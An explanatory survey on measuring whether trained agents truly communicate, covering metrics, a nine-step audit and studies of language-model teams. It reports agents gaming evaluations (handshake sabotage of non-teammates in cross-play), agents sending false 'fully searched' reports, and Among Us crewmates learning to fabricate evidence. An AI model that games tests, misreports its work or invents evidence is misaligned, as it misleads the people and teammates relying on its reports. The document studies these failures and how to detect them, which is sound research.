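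Researchers care about compositionality mainly because a speaker that combines known parts should be able to describe new combinations. The evidence that topographic similarity predicts this ability is mixed. In *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023), 30 pairs of agents learned a reconstruction task. Validation accuracy had a correlation of about 0.75 with accuracy on new inputs, but topographic similarity predicted it better. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found no such relationship in games where agents had to pick out an image, even when distance was measured by the attributes of the pictured faces instead of by image features. Ben Zion and colleagues list *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) among the works that argue against a link.

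The type of game may explain part of the disagreement. Reconstruction rewards a speaker for grouping similar inputs, while discrimination doesn't. On the coloured shapes, topographic similarity was 0.34 after reconstruction training and 0.09 after discrimination training. But on the digits, the scores were almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.36, despite the large difference in semantic consistency.

The metric also penalises synonyms. Two very different messages can describe the same thing, as captions often do, so Ben Zion and colleagues compare only inputs whose messages are the same or similar.

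### Efficiency indices

Researchers who have to limit bandwidth want agents to succeed with less communication. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes three indices for this:

entropy index = H / S

specialisation index = ξ / S

topology index = S / C

S is the success rate, H the average message entropy, ξ the average cosine similarity between different agents' messages, and C the number of messages sent. The first two indices are meant to be low and the third high. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) study the entropy index on its own in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*.

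H here is not the message entropy described earlier. Each message is a list of 128 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues turn the sizes of those numbers into probabilities:

p_k = |m_k| / Σ |m_j|, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The result describes how evenly the components of one message share its total size. It involves no comparison between messages sent in different situations, which is what determines how much information they carry. The two can come apart completely, as a derivation from the formula shows (these speakers are hypothetical):

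| Speaker | H (bits) | Information carried (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always sends a 1 followed by 127 zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a single 1, whose position names one of 128 equally likely situations | 0 | 7 |
| Always sends 128 ones | 7 | 0 |
| Sends 128 components of 1 or −1, with signs that depend on the situation | 7 | up to 128 |

If the first speaker's other 127 components are 0.00001 instead of exactly zero, H is still only 0.02 bits. Dividing by the success rate doesn't help, because an H of zero gives a perfect index at any success rate above zero.

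Adding the specialisation index doesn't exclude empty messages. If each agent always puts its single 1 in a position no other agent uses, the similarity between agents is also zero. The team then gets zero on both indices, even though each message only identifies its sender.

The trained systems did not collapse like this. Both papers added the penalty to five existing algorithms, using a simulated road junction that five cars have to cross without colliding. The penalty's weight was 1% of the ordinary loss divided by the index, so the penalty was only about 1% of that loss unless the weight reached a preset limit. The success rate was supposed to adjust the strength of the penalty, but it cancels out of this calculation.

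Zhang and colleagues report success rates and entropy indices with and without the penalty. Multiplying the two recovers the approximate entropy:

| Algorithm | Success rate, without → with | Entropy index, without → with | Implied entropy (bits), without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommNet | 0.74 → 0.90 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 5.6 → 5.0 |
| GA-Comm | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.21 → 5.21 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| TarMAC | 0.76 → 0.96 | 7.71 → 6.86 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
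| MAGIC | 0.89 → 1.00 | 6.71 → 5.59 | 6.0 → 5.6 |
| IC3Net | 0.85 → 0.98 | 5.67 → 5.21 | 4.8 → 5.1 |

Success rose for four of the five algorithms, a real gain, although it rests on three seeds in one environment. Measured by the best result during training, GA-Comm fell slightly, from 0.975 to 0.962. More compact messages can't be the general explanation, because for TarMAC and IC3Net the implied entropy rose under a penalty designed to lower it. For those two, the index improved only because success did.

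Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty narrows the search for a protocol and steadies the gradients. That could help agents learn even if their messages become no more informative. Neither paper measures how much information the messages carry across situations. The 2026 paper describes messages becoming more homogeneous during training and treats this as a sign of efficiency, but messages that had stopped carrying information would also look homogeneous.

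*Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports success rates of 0.95 to 1.00 with both the entropy and specialisation penalties, up from a range of 0.72 to 0.96. It uses the topology index to evaluate the results but leaves it out of the loss, because some of the algorithms always use every link and the index offers little signal for training. Success is the numerator of the index, so the index rises with success even if the agents send just as many messages. Success and the index both rose by 12% for MAGIC and by 3% for GA-Comm. The index rose much faster than success only for CommNet, by 53% against 38%.

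## Testing whether a metric still measures communication after training

Agents trained on a communication metric usually score well on it, whether or not they communicate. To tell whether they do, an evaluator needs evidence that was not a direct target of training. An audit can gather this evidence in nine steps. The first three need little more than the trained agents and some test games, while most of the others need new training runs.

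### 1. State what good communication should achieve

The evaluator first writes down what the messages are for, without mentioning the metric. In the four-box game, the listener should open the right box more often than it could without the speaker. Protocol D does not meet this goal, even though it has the highest possible scores for signalling and influence. It would meet a goal such as "messages should be informative", because that goal only restates the metric.

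This is also the time to set pass marks, since someone who has seen the results can nearly always choose a threshold that the results meet. For example, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) requires messages meant to describe the sender's own state to carry more than 100 times as much information about that state as about the other agent's, measured on 10,000 held-out episodes. A ratio is a weak pass mark, though, because messages that carry 0.001 bits about the other agent would pass with only 0.11 bits about the sender. Also requiring a minimum number of bits about the sender would fix this.

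### 2. Find the score's floor

Next, the evaluator computes the same metric when messages can't matter. One way is to shuffle messages across test games, which takes minutes. Training agents whose messages never arrive takes a full set of runs, but it is a better comparison because in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, such agents had just as much speaker consistency as normal ones.

If the metric was part of training, the baseline agents, whose messages are scrambled, must be trained with the same bonus. With four boxes, a speaker rewarded for signalling reaches the maximum of 2 bits even if none of its symbols reach the listener. The baseline then equals the maximum, so the score is no evidence of communication. An evaluator who only shuffled the trained agents' messages would get a baseline near zero and miss this.

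### 3. Swap messages between matched situations

The evaluator replaces each message with a real one from another game to test whether the listener depends on what it receives. This requires only test games. Blanking the messages is less reliable, because a row of zeros can disrupt a network that has never received one. Eccles and colleagues' listeners are a partial exception, since the listening loss runs their networks on zeros throughout training. In the four-box game, swapping messages cuts protocol A's success from 100% to 25% and leaves the other three protocols at 25%.

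The replacement messages have to come from games in which the listener sees the same thing. Suppose the listener can see that box 2 is empty. A random swap will sometimes give it the symbol for box 2. This contradiction never occurs in ordinary play, so if the listener fails, the cause may again be confusion. In long episodes, the evaluator should swap the whole sequence of messages, or the new messages may contradict earlier ones.

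Two studies of language models that exchange internal representations choose replacement messages in other ways. *LatBridge* (2026) uses replacements of the same length from tasks of the same type, and varies how much of each message it replaces. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) requires, for one of its tasks, the replacement to come from a question with a different answer. This requirement makes the test more sensitive, but it changes what a drop means. In the four-box game, protocol A's win rate would fall to 0% instead of 25%, because its listener would always go to a wrong box. The 100-point drop would overstate how much the channel contributes, since a team without messages still wins a quarter of its games.

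*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* adds a check on the test. If the evaluator swaps in a message and then restores the original, the measured effect must be exactly zero, and any other result means there is a bug.

A swap doesn't show what the listener does with a particular message. Eccles and colleagues tested that with the override in Treasure Hunt described earlier, which sent the collector a single symbol from step 100 onwards. They measured how long it took to get close to the bottom of the tunnel that the symbol indicated:

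| Run | Steps, normal messages | Steps, overridden messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median reward | 100.6 ± 14.7 | 36.1 ± 3.3 |
| Highest reward | 85.4 ± 14.1 | 41.3 ± 7.9 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 100 episodes. In both runs the collector arrived much sooner, so it was acting on the symbol. Holding a different symbol constant would have been a useful control, because any constant signal might make a collector move more decisively. The test also can't show that the normal messages help. Protocol D's listener would pass the test, because it opens box 3 when it is sent the symbol for box 3.

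### 4. Retrain without the channel

A team may depend on its messages and still do no better than if it had been trained without them. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a second set of agents from scratch without a channel. This takes about as much compute as the original training. An evaluator who can do only one new set of runs should probably choose this one, because it directly measures what the channel adds to performance.

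Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran this comparison on three simulated robot tasks that resemble the four-box game. One robot sees a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other has to act on it. In the first task, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle must drive there. In the second, two arms move a shared object, but only one of them knows the target. In the third, two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles. Messages carry 2 bits per decision, and each condition has 25 random seeds:

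| Task | No messages | Learned messages | Hand-written code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer and vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids hardly needed messages, because each could feel through the handles where the other was going, so their tiny gain isn't evidence against the learned code. For the two arms, the learned messages added 0.068, which was indistinguishable from zero. The hand-written code shows that 2 bits were enough for that task and that messages could help, which a reader couldn't tell from the learned result alone. Such a code is easy to write when the hidden variable has only four values.

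Chauhan and Bera count the bits a channel could carry instead of measuring the entropy of the messages the agents send. Entropy would make a code that had collapsed to one symbol look efficient.

Comparing agents that communicate with agents that have no channel can exaggerate the gain from communication if the agents without a channel perform worse than they could. The ground vehicle trained without messages never reached its goal, but a scripted vehicle without messages reached it 24% of the time. Measured against the scripted vehicle, the learned messages raised the success rate by 74 percentage points instead of 98. Researchers will also exaggerate the gain if they tune their communicating agents more carefully than the ones without a channel.

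### 5. Train a fresh partner for each agent

If the channel adds little, the evaluator will want to know which agent is at fault. Eccles and colleagues define two quantities that help. R is the average task reward:

listener power = R(best listener, current speaker) − R(best listener, no channel)

speaker power = R(current listener, best speaker) − R(current listener, random speaker)

The random speaker picks every symbol equally often. Listener power is the reward a listener could gain by using the messages it currently gets. Speaker power is the reward a speaker could gain by choosing its symbols well for its current listener. The names are easy to misread, because listener power depends on the speaker's current code and speaker power depends on the listener's current reactions.

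In protocol A, the best listener wins every game, compared with a quarter without a channel, so listener power is 0.75. In B, C and D, no listener can use the symbols to find the prize, so listener power is zero. Speaker power is 0.75 wherever the listener obeys, because the best speaker would win every game and a random one a quarter. It is zero in B, where the listener ignores the symbol. Two more teams complete the picture:

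| Team | Reward | Listener power | Speaker power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: names the box, listener obeys | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B: names the colour, listener ignores it | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C: random symbols, listener obeys | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D: names the colour, listener obeys | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Names the box, listener ignores it | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Names the box, listener is off by one | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

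Low listener power with high speaker power suggests that the problem is in the speaker, as in C and D. The reverse suggests that it is in the listener. If both are zero, as in B, neither agent can improve by changing alone. If both are high but the reward is low, each agent would work well with a different partner, but the two have failed to settle on one code. These two measures can't distinguish C from D, but the mutual information between symbol and observation can, since it is zero in C and 2 bits in D.

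The two powers have different baselines, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. If the prize is in box 1 seven times out of ten, listener power is only 0.3 even with a perfect code, because a listener without messages already wins 70% of its games. Speaker power is still 0.75 with an obedient listener, because the random speaker misleads it three times out of four.

Eccles and colleagues could calculate the best partners exactly in their digit task, which had 20 symbols and known answers. In larger tasks, an evaluator has to freeze one agent and train a new partner for it. *Emergent Communication* does this with a fresh listener, called a probe, in a reconstruction game. The agents' loss there splits into two parts:

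loss = H(X | M) + average KL(best listener ‖ current listener)

The first part, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object X that remains once the message M is known. The second part is how far the listener is from the best possible reading of the messages. The probe's loss estimates the first part, and the original listener's loss minus the probe's loss estimates the second.

The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million combinations, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. On new objects, the speaker's messages remained almost unambiguous, but the original listener's interpretations moved further and further from the best reading. Someone who saw only the team's failures on new objects might have wrongly blamed the speaker.

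However, the result depends on the probe's training data. The probe that showed the messages to be unambiguous had trained on objects from the full range. A probe trained only on the original 4,000 objects got 58% of the attributes of new objects right. The speaker gave new objects distinct messages, but a listener couldn't work out what many of them meant from the old ones. Restarting the listener after every speaker update, and stopping its training before it overfitted, raised the 58% to 95%.

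The paper considers the probe too resource-intensive to use except for diagnosis. A more serious weakness is that the fresh partner may fail to learn. Chauhan and Bera's two arms reached a success rate of 0.857 when training began with a receiver that had already learned the hand-written code, compared with 0.562 from scratch. The agents could evidently use and keep a good code but seldom discovered one, so a fresh partner's poor performance is only weak evidence against the frozen agent. The evaluator can check the method by training the same kind of fresh listener on a hand-written code and seeing whether it succeeds.

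### 6. Try new partners and new situations

Cross-play pairs agents from separately trained teams. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced it as "a cheap proxy" for how well a training method might prepare agents to coordinate with people. For two teams, the score is

XP = ½ [ R(speaker 1, listener 2) + R(speaker 2, listener 1) ]

and researchers usually report how far its average falls below the reward that teams earn with their own partners. It requires no new training if several seeds already exist.

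Cross-play scores are easy to misinterpret when codes are arbitrary. Two perfect four-box teams with randomly chosen codes agree on one box in four on average, so their expected cross-play score is 25%, no better than that of teams following protocol D. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) likewise predicts that separately trained agents will cooperate only if they happen to learn the same code.

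Chauhan and Bera found a drop of this kind in the observer-and-vehicle task. Success fell from 0.980 with the original partner to 0.144 with unfamiliar partners, across all 600 ordered pairs of seeds. The scripted vehicle succeeded more often than that with no messages.

An evaluator can try to translate between codes before scoring them. For two perfect four-box teams, one of the 24 possible translations restores every win, but for two teams following protocol D, none helps. The evaluator has to choose the translation on one set of games and score it on another, because the best of 24 will look good by luck. The best translation Chauhan and Bera could construct recovered at most about a quarter of the lost success, and even a shuffled control recovered a little, so the teams' codes differed in more than the names of the symbols.

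A low cross-play score counts against a team only if step 1 included working with unfamiliar partners. If it did, it is worth testing the team with partners of varying unfamiliarity. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes between agents trained from other seeds, agents trained by other methods, and people. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that pairs of agents trained by different methods did particularly badly, while its own method held up better than the others when agents from different seeds were paired. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that agents trained in larger populations understood other groups better.

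Adding a new partner can also reveal faults that don't show up in the reward. In work by Kondylidis and colleagues, the agents in some pairs interpreted signals in opposite ways without losing any reward, and the mismatch caused failures only after a third agent joined.

Sharing a training method may be enough for separately trained agents to coordinate, if the method discourages arbitrary conventions. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers to imitate independent programmers implementing Other-Play. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between agents from the same implementation and 4.85 between agents from different ones. They had first discarded 11 of the 22 implementations because their agents played poorly with their own partners, and they tested only one method in one game.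 Still, the result suggests that pairing agents trained from different seeds is a fair substitute for testing with independent programmers, which takes much more work.

Testing agents in new situations can expose a speaker that reports the wrong thing. Suppose the colour of the light matched the prize's location in 80% of training games. A speaker that names the colour then wins 80% of the time with a listener that follows its messages, and both agents look competent. If the evaluator makes the light independent of the prize, their success falls to 25%, but the evaluator has to think of varying the light first.

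### 7. Raise the metric's weight in steps

The evaluator then trains new agents with the metric at several weights, starting from zero, and plots the metric against task reward. The influence reward in the four-box game shows what to look for. With a listener that always obeys, a speaker that earns one prize per win and w prizes per bit of influence does best by naming the right box with probability

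q = 2^(1/w) / (2^(1/w) + 3)

The optimum at each weight is then:

| Weight w | Influence (bits) | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.92 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 32% |

Here the metric and the reward move in opposite directions from the start, whereas a bonus that helps agents begin to communicate should raise both at first. An evaluator who tried only weights of 0.1 and 1 would see the damage but miss that most of it occurs between 0.2 and 0.5.

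The sweep should include a task that agents can already learn without the bonus. In the observer-and-vehicle task, Chauhan and Bera's version of Eccles and colleagues' losses reached a success rate of 0.931. RIAL, the method Eccles and colleagues originally added those losses to, reached 0.998 without them. This difference suggests that a bonus designed to start communication can slightly reduce success when communication would have started anyway, though the paper doesn't test the difference directly.

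Six weights with ten seeds each require 60 training runs, so this step often takes the most compute. The same plot over training time can guide early stopping. Researchers who pick the best weight from the plot should train new seeds at that weight before reporting a result.

### 8. Train agents on the metric alone

At the end of that range, the evaluator trains agents only on the metric and records how high the metric's score goes while task reward stays at the level agents could reach without messages. If agents can match a trained team's score this way, that score is poor evidence of communication.

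In the four-box game, the mutual information between the symbol and everything the speaker sees can reach the full 2 bits with 25% success, as protocol D shows. The mutual information between the symbol and the prize's location can also reach 2 bits with 25% success, because nothing trains the listener. In this second case, however, a fresh listener would win every game with the same messages. The evaluator should therefore measure listener power before rejecting a metric that fails this step.

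This kind of training can also reveal exploits that nobody had thought of. Weil and colleagues' listening score compares a listener's choice before reading messages with its choice afterwards. Subtracting the correct choices that messages spoil doesn't stop a listener from inflating the score. If box 1 holds the prize 70% of the time and box 2 holds it 10% of the time, the listener can choose box 2 first and then switch to box 1. It scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 even if the messages are random.

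The step needs only one set of runs per metric. A high score while reward stays at chance shows that the metric can be exploited, but a low score may only mean that training got stuck, as it did when Eccles and colleagues maximised mutual information directly.

### 9. Keep at least one measure out of training and selection

Before training begins, the evaluator has to set aside at least one measure that will play no part in the training objective, the choice of hyperparameters or the choice of which agents to keep. This takes no computing time. Once a researcher has used that measure to pick between two checkpoints, it is no longer independent evidence.

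For agents trained on influence, CIC isn't an independent test because it measures the training reward under another name. Listener power would be a better choice because it depends on whether the messages help somebody find the prize.

Using a range of metrics, as Lowe and colleagues advise, gives much protection only if the metrics fail for different reasons. If five metrics each miss a certain fault 30% of the time, all five miss it about once in 400 cases when their misses are independent, but 30% of the time when they always miss it in the same cases. Signalling information and influence are both calculated without reference to the task, so more metrics like them would not detect protocol D.

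A larger battery also produces more false alarms and false successes. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one is positive by luck is 34%. Researchers should decide in advance which results count, or correct for the number of tests. If they select agents by their average score across the battery, that average becomes a new target that agents can exploit.

### Count training runs, not test games

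A thousand test games can give a precise measurement of one trained team, but they don't show whether another training run would produce a similar team. When the claim is about a training method, each seed therefore counts as one data point, no matter how many games its team plays.

None of Eccles and colleagues' 50 runs with the influence reward learned the digit task. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0 to 7%, so success may still be possible. With no successes in ten runs, the same formula would give an upper limit of 28%, and with none in five, 43%. In Treasure Hunt, 28% of runs without any bonus were good, so a sample of five would have contained no good run about a fifth of the time.

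An average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail, which plotting every seed makes visible. Chauhan and Bera's two arms had an average success rate of 0.562 with learned messages, but the seeds fell into two groups, and the mean of the middle half of seeds was 0.482. With the hand-written code, the middle half had a perfect score, but a few failures pulled the average down to 0.936.

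When a difference isn't significant, the evaluator should report how large it could still be. Between the two arms, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the learned messages' advantage over silence was 0.202. This is less than half the hand-written code's gain of 0.441, so the experiment had enough seeds to show that learning fell well short of that code. To show that an effect is negligible, an evaluator has to choose a margin beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

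Cross-play needs particular care because every seed appears in many pairs. Chauhan and Bera's 600 pairs come from 25 training runs. Wolski and colleagues recommend using each seed in only one pairing per implementation, which keeps the results independent and the confidence interval valid. They also argue that weak seeds take part in too many games when every seed plays every other, but using each seed once doesn't make the average fairer. With three weak seeds out of eight, the expected share of pairs that include a weak one is 18 in 28 under either method.

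### When agents game the tests

An agent can also learn to do well on an intervention test if the test influences training or selection. Suppose a researcher keeps the teams whose success falls most when their messages are swapped. In a version of the four-box game, both agents can see the light, and the listener can find the prize 90% of the time by searching. The speaker sends a symbol naming the light's colour, and the listener searches only if the symbol matches the light.

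This team wins 90% of its games with normal messages. When messages are swapped at random between games, the symbol matches the light a quarter of the time, so success falls to 22.5%. The listener seems to depend heavily on its messages, although they contain only information it can already see. Retraining without the channel reveals this redundancy, because the new team also wins 90%. Testing a fresh listener also reveals it, because that listener's power is zero. Swapping messages only between games with the same light would reveal it too, since every symbol would then match, but the evaluator would need to know to match on the light.

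Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, observed this kind of behaviour in a test with swapped partners. They wanted a varied set of teams, so they trained each new team to score well with its own members and badly with members of earlier teams. Low cross-play scores were supposed to show that the new team had a different strategy, but agents could instead learn a "handshake", an action that tested whether their partner was a teammate. In a cooking game, for example, an agent might put a plate in an odd place, cooperate if its partner picked the plate up, and sabotage the game otherwise.

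The effect was measured in a simpler game, in which two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. When paired with the earlier team, the new agents stepped off in 16% of games.

The remedy, mixed-play, begins an episode with a random mixture of moves from the agent's own team and from cross-play. At a random moment, it switches to the agent's own team and rewards good play from then on. An agent can then no longer tell from a partner's odd move that sabotage will be rewarded. At a moderate weight, the agents never stepped off the line, and their score with their own partners rose from 1.62 to a perfect 2.00. At twice that weight, they copied the earlier team's moves in 24% of games, so the set was less varied. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) proposes a version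 that needs less computation because it starts simulated games from positions reached in cross-play.

The same idea could protect the message-swap test. If training occasionally swapped a message and still rewarded the team for finding the prize, a listener that gave up after a mismatch would lose reward. But agents trained this way would learn to rely less on their messages, so a smaller drop in the swap test would no longer mean that the channel was useless. Retraining without the channel avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the agents under test.

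## Applying the tests to teams of language models

Language models that work together already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code. Because people can read the messages, they may judge communication by reading a sample, counting messages or asking another model to grade them. These methods examine only what an agent sent. They don't show whether another agent opened the message, and an unopened message has no effect, even if it is clear and accurate.

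Ordinary language also makes mutual information harder to estimate, because sentences, like real-valued messages, almost never repeat. But it makes interventions easier, because an evaluator can write a message with any content and see how the receiver responds.

### Swapping messages written in words

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compares a receiving model's answers under three conditions: no message, the sender's original message, and a message that reaches the opposite conclusion. The task and the receiver's own evidence stay the same. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, messages often helped receivers that would otherwise have been wrong. But when a receiver would have been right on its own, an incorrect message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the audited harmful cases, the receiver copied the sender's wrong answer. A measure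 of influence would count all of these cases as successful listening.

A receiver may also react to a message for reasons unrelated to its content. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) includes a control that gives the receiver a message about a different question. With a small pair of models on one question set, these messages turned 78 wrong answers into right ones and 47 right answers into wrong ones. Corrections outnumbered new errors in all seven combinations of models and tasks. An evaluator who compared real messages only with silence would attribute some of this effect to the messages' content.

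*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measures the two effects separately. It holds everything before the message fixed, then delivers the real message, a placebo in the same format, or no message. In risky situations, the receiving agent violated its policy 21.4% of the time with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. About a fifth of the increase over no message therefore remained without the real message's content. Real messages also improved success on harmless tasks, so blocking them would have lost that benefit.

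*The Trace Is the State* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error from estimating a message's contribution by deleting it. The limit is the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the distance between what the receiver sees with and without the message. If the receiver's prompt contains the message word for word and the sender never sends a blank, the two sets of prompts don't overlap. The distance then takes its maximum value of 1, so the limit equals the full range of possible outcomes and doesn't rule out any error.

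### Posting, reading and using

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents communicate without instructions to do so. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only eight inputs per function. All five had the same functions, so pooling their results would have given each agent 40 results per function, but nobody told them this. The prompt mentioned a shared message board in one condition, and the agents worked in isolation in the other.

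The researchers ran 13 models on ten matched sets of functions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5. Seven of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Messages per run | Score in isolation | Gain with the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
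| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Across all 13 models, the number of messages correlates with gain at about 0.77, but almost all of that correlation comes from the three models that posted most. Among those three, Astra posted the most and gained the least.

Eichhorn and colleagues also logged reading separately from posting, which explains Fable's result. Its agents posted 4.8 messages per run, almost exactly one each. In most runs, they checked an empty board, solved the task alone and posted a summary at the end. Only 4% of the agents read another agent's message, and none did when the researchers allowed 16 or 32 tests per function.

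Agents can also read a message without using it. In another experiment, the researchers removed the board and left a data request signed by a fictitious agent in a shared folder. Of 150 GPT-6 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none wrote a message in reply.

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra split 1,243 messages from the agents' board into 3,326 units and label each by function, such as assertion or request. Assertions made up 92% of Fable's units. Argon's agents gave each other instructions more often than Astra's or Sol's did (18% of units, against 9% and 8%). In one run, Argon's agents asked teammates not to use their tests until the group had a plan, while Astra's agents, working on the same functions, shared no results until they had used seven of their eight tests. Early planning may well explain Argon's larger gain, but the evidence comes from a few runs that the researchers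 chose.

No person checked the labels, and the annotator was one of the models under study, although the transcripts didn't name the models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution. Its annotator labelled 7,167 messages, notes and reasoning traces without seeing which model wrote them or how much reward it earned, so it couldn't simply favour the better team. Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether teammates used a message, because "assertion" fits a report that four teammates used as well as one that nobody opened. The benchmark's evidence that communication matters comes from runs with the channel removed.

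Eichhorn and colleagues carried out two of the audit steps in the previous section. They ran the comparison without a channel, which required no retraining because the models had never been trained to rely on the board, and they tried new situations by varying the number of tests and of shared functions. They didn't swap messages, train fresh partners or mix different models in one group. Their condition with no shared functions is similar to a message swap, since teammates' data then concern the wrong functions. But they compared it with isolation runs in which most agents had other functions, and they warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication. They also acknowledge that they recorded what agents retrieved but not whether agents used it.

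### Teams trained on a shared reward

In *s³* ("simple scaling of swarms"), Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four small language models that decide for themselves when to send and read messages. The team earns a shared reward if at least one agent succeeds, minus a penalty of up to a quarter for the text it generated. Messages earn no direct reward.

In one task, each agent holds a private number from 1 to 99, and an agent has to submit all four in order. An agent has about a six in a million chance of guessing the other three numbers, so success is good evidence of communication, as it is in the four-box game. The trained teams succeeded 93% of the time. Teams whose agents earned reward only for their own correct answers succeeded 13% of the time, although they sent more messages. By the end of training, the successful teams sent about 4.2 messages, roughly one broadcast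 per agent, so ranking the teams by message count would have put the best one last.

Individual reward failed because withholding a number hurt only the teammates who needed it, so the reward favoured silence. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one.

In the other task, the agents search a maze of 391 rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scripted demonstrations. Success rates with four agents were:

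| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reward, messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Messages seem to add 19 percentage points when the baseline is the team without messages, but only 9 when the baseline is four agents trained alone. The team without messages was at a disadvantage because it started from a model trained on demonstrations in which agents used messages to divide the maze, and then could not send any. The solo agents learned from demonstrations without messages, so they are closer to the baseline that Lowe and colleagues recommend. The 9-point advantage over them was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

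The advantage also depended on team size. Measured against the same number of solo agents, it was 4.7 points with two agents, 9.4 with four, 7.3 with six and 0.5 with eight. With sixteen it was zero, because solo agents already found nearly every exit. An evaluator who tested only one size could have concluded that messages helped considerably or that they didn't help at all.

Jha and colleagues' analysis of agents' messages shows why text needs checking against behaviour. After reading that a teammate had claimed a door, agents chose a different door 58% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if they chose among three doors at random. The 58% figure therefore does not by itself show that agents used the messages. The right baseline is probably lower than 67%, because agents without messages tend to take the first door on the list. Swapping claims between matched mazes would measure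 it.

Agents also reported that parts of the maze had been fully searched when they hadn't. When the sender of such a report had seen at most half of the branch, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time, and 65% of those false reports still said that the sender had checked every door, a phrase that came from the demonstrations. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. A model that graded only the text would probably rate these reports highly for being specific, but checking them against the log of moves immediately shows that they are false.

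This study includes a baseline without a channel, tests at new team sizes and measures of communication that were not part of the reward. It leaves out message swaps, fresh partners and cross-play. It also has only one training run per condition, and its six evaluation seeds all test the same trained models. Neither study trained agents on a communication metric, so there was no metric weight to raise in steps.

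### Rewarding agents for moving beliefs towards the truth

Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did train on such a metric. Their agents play a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to complete tasks and identify one imposter, who is trying to kill them. After each message in a discussion, the game asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for. The speaker's reward is

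r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates assign to the true imposter.

Suppose a listener suspects four players equally, and an accusation raises its suspicion of the accused to 70% and lowers its suspicion of the others to 10% each. A speaker that accuses all four equally often would earn 0.64 bits from the social influence reward whoever it named. The belief reward for that listener is 0.45 if the accused is the imposter and −0.15 otherwise. Random accusations are right a quarter of the time, so their average belief reward is zero, and a speaker earns a positive average only if it names the imposter more often than that.

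The full method won about twice as often as plain reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from training the listeners to predict the imposter, and relatively little came from the speaking reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* also found listening easier to train. In the game Avalon, one model's accuracy at inferring hidden teams rose from about 0.55 to 0.78, while gains in influence depended more on how the researchers defined the reward.

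The crewmates also learned to lie, and would "often simply make up evidence" to convince others to vote for the right player. The reward depends on whether listeners suspect the imposter, so an invented sighting that correctly points to the imposter is rewarded as much as a real one.

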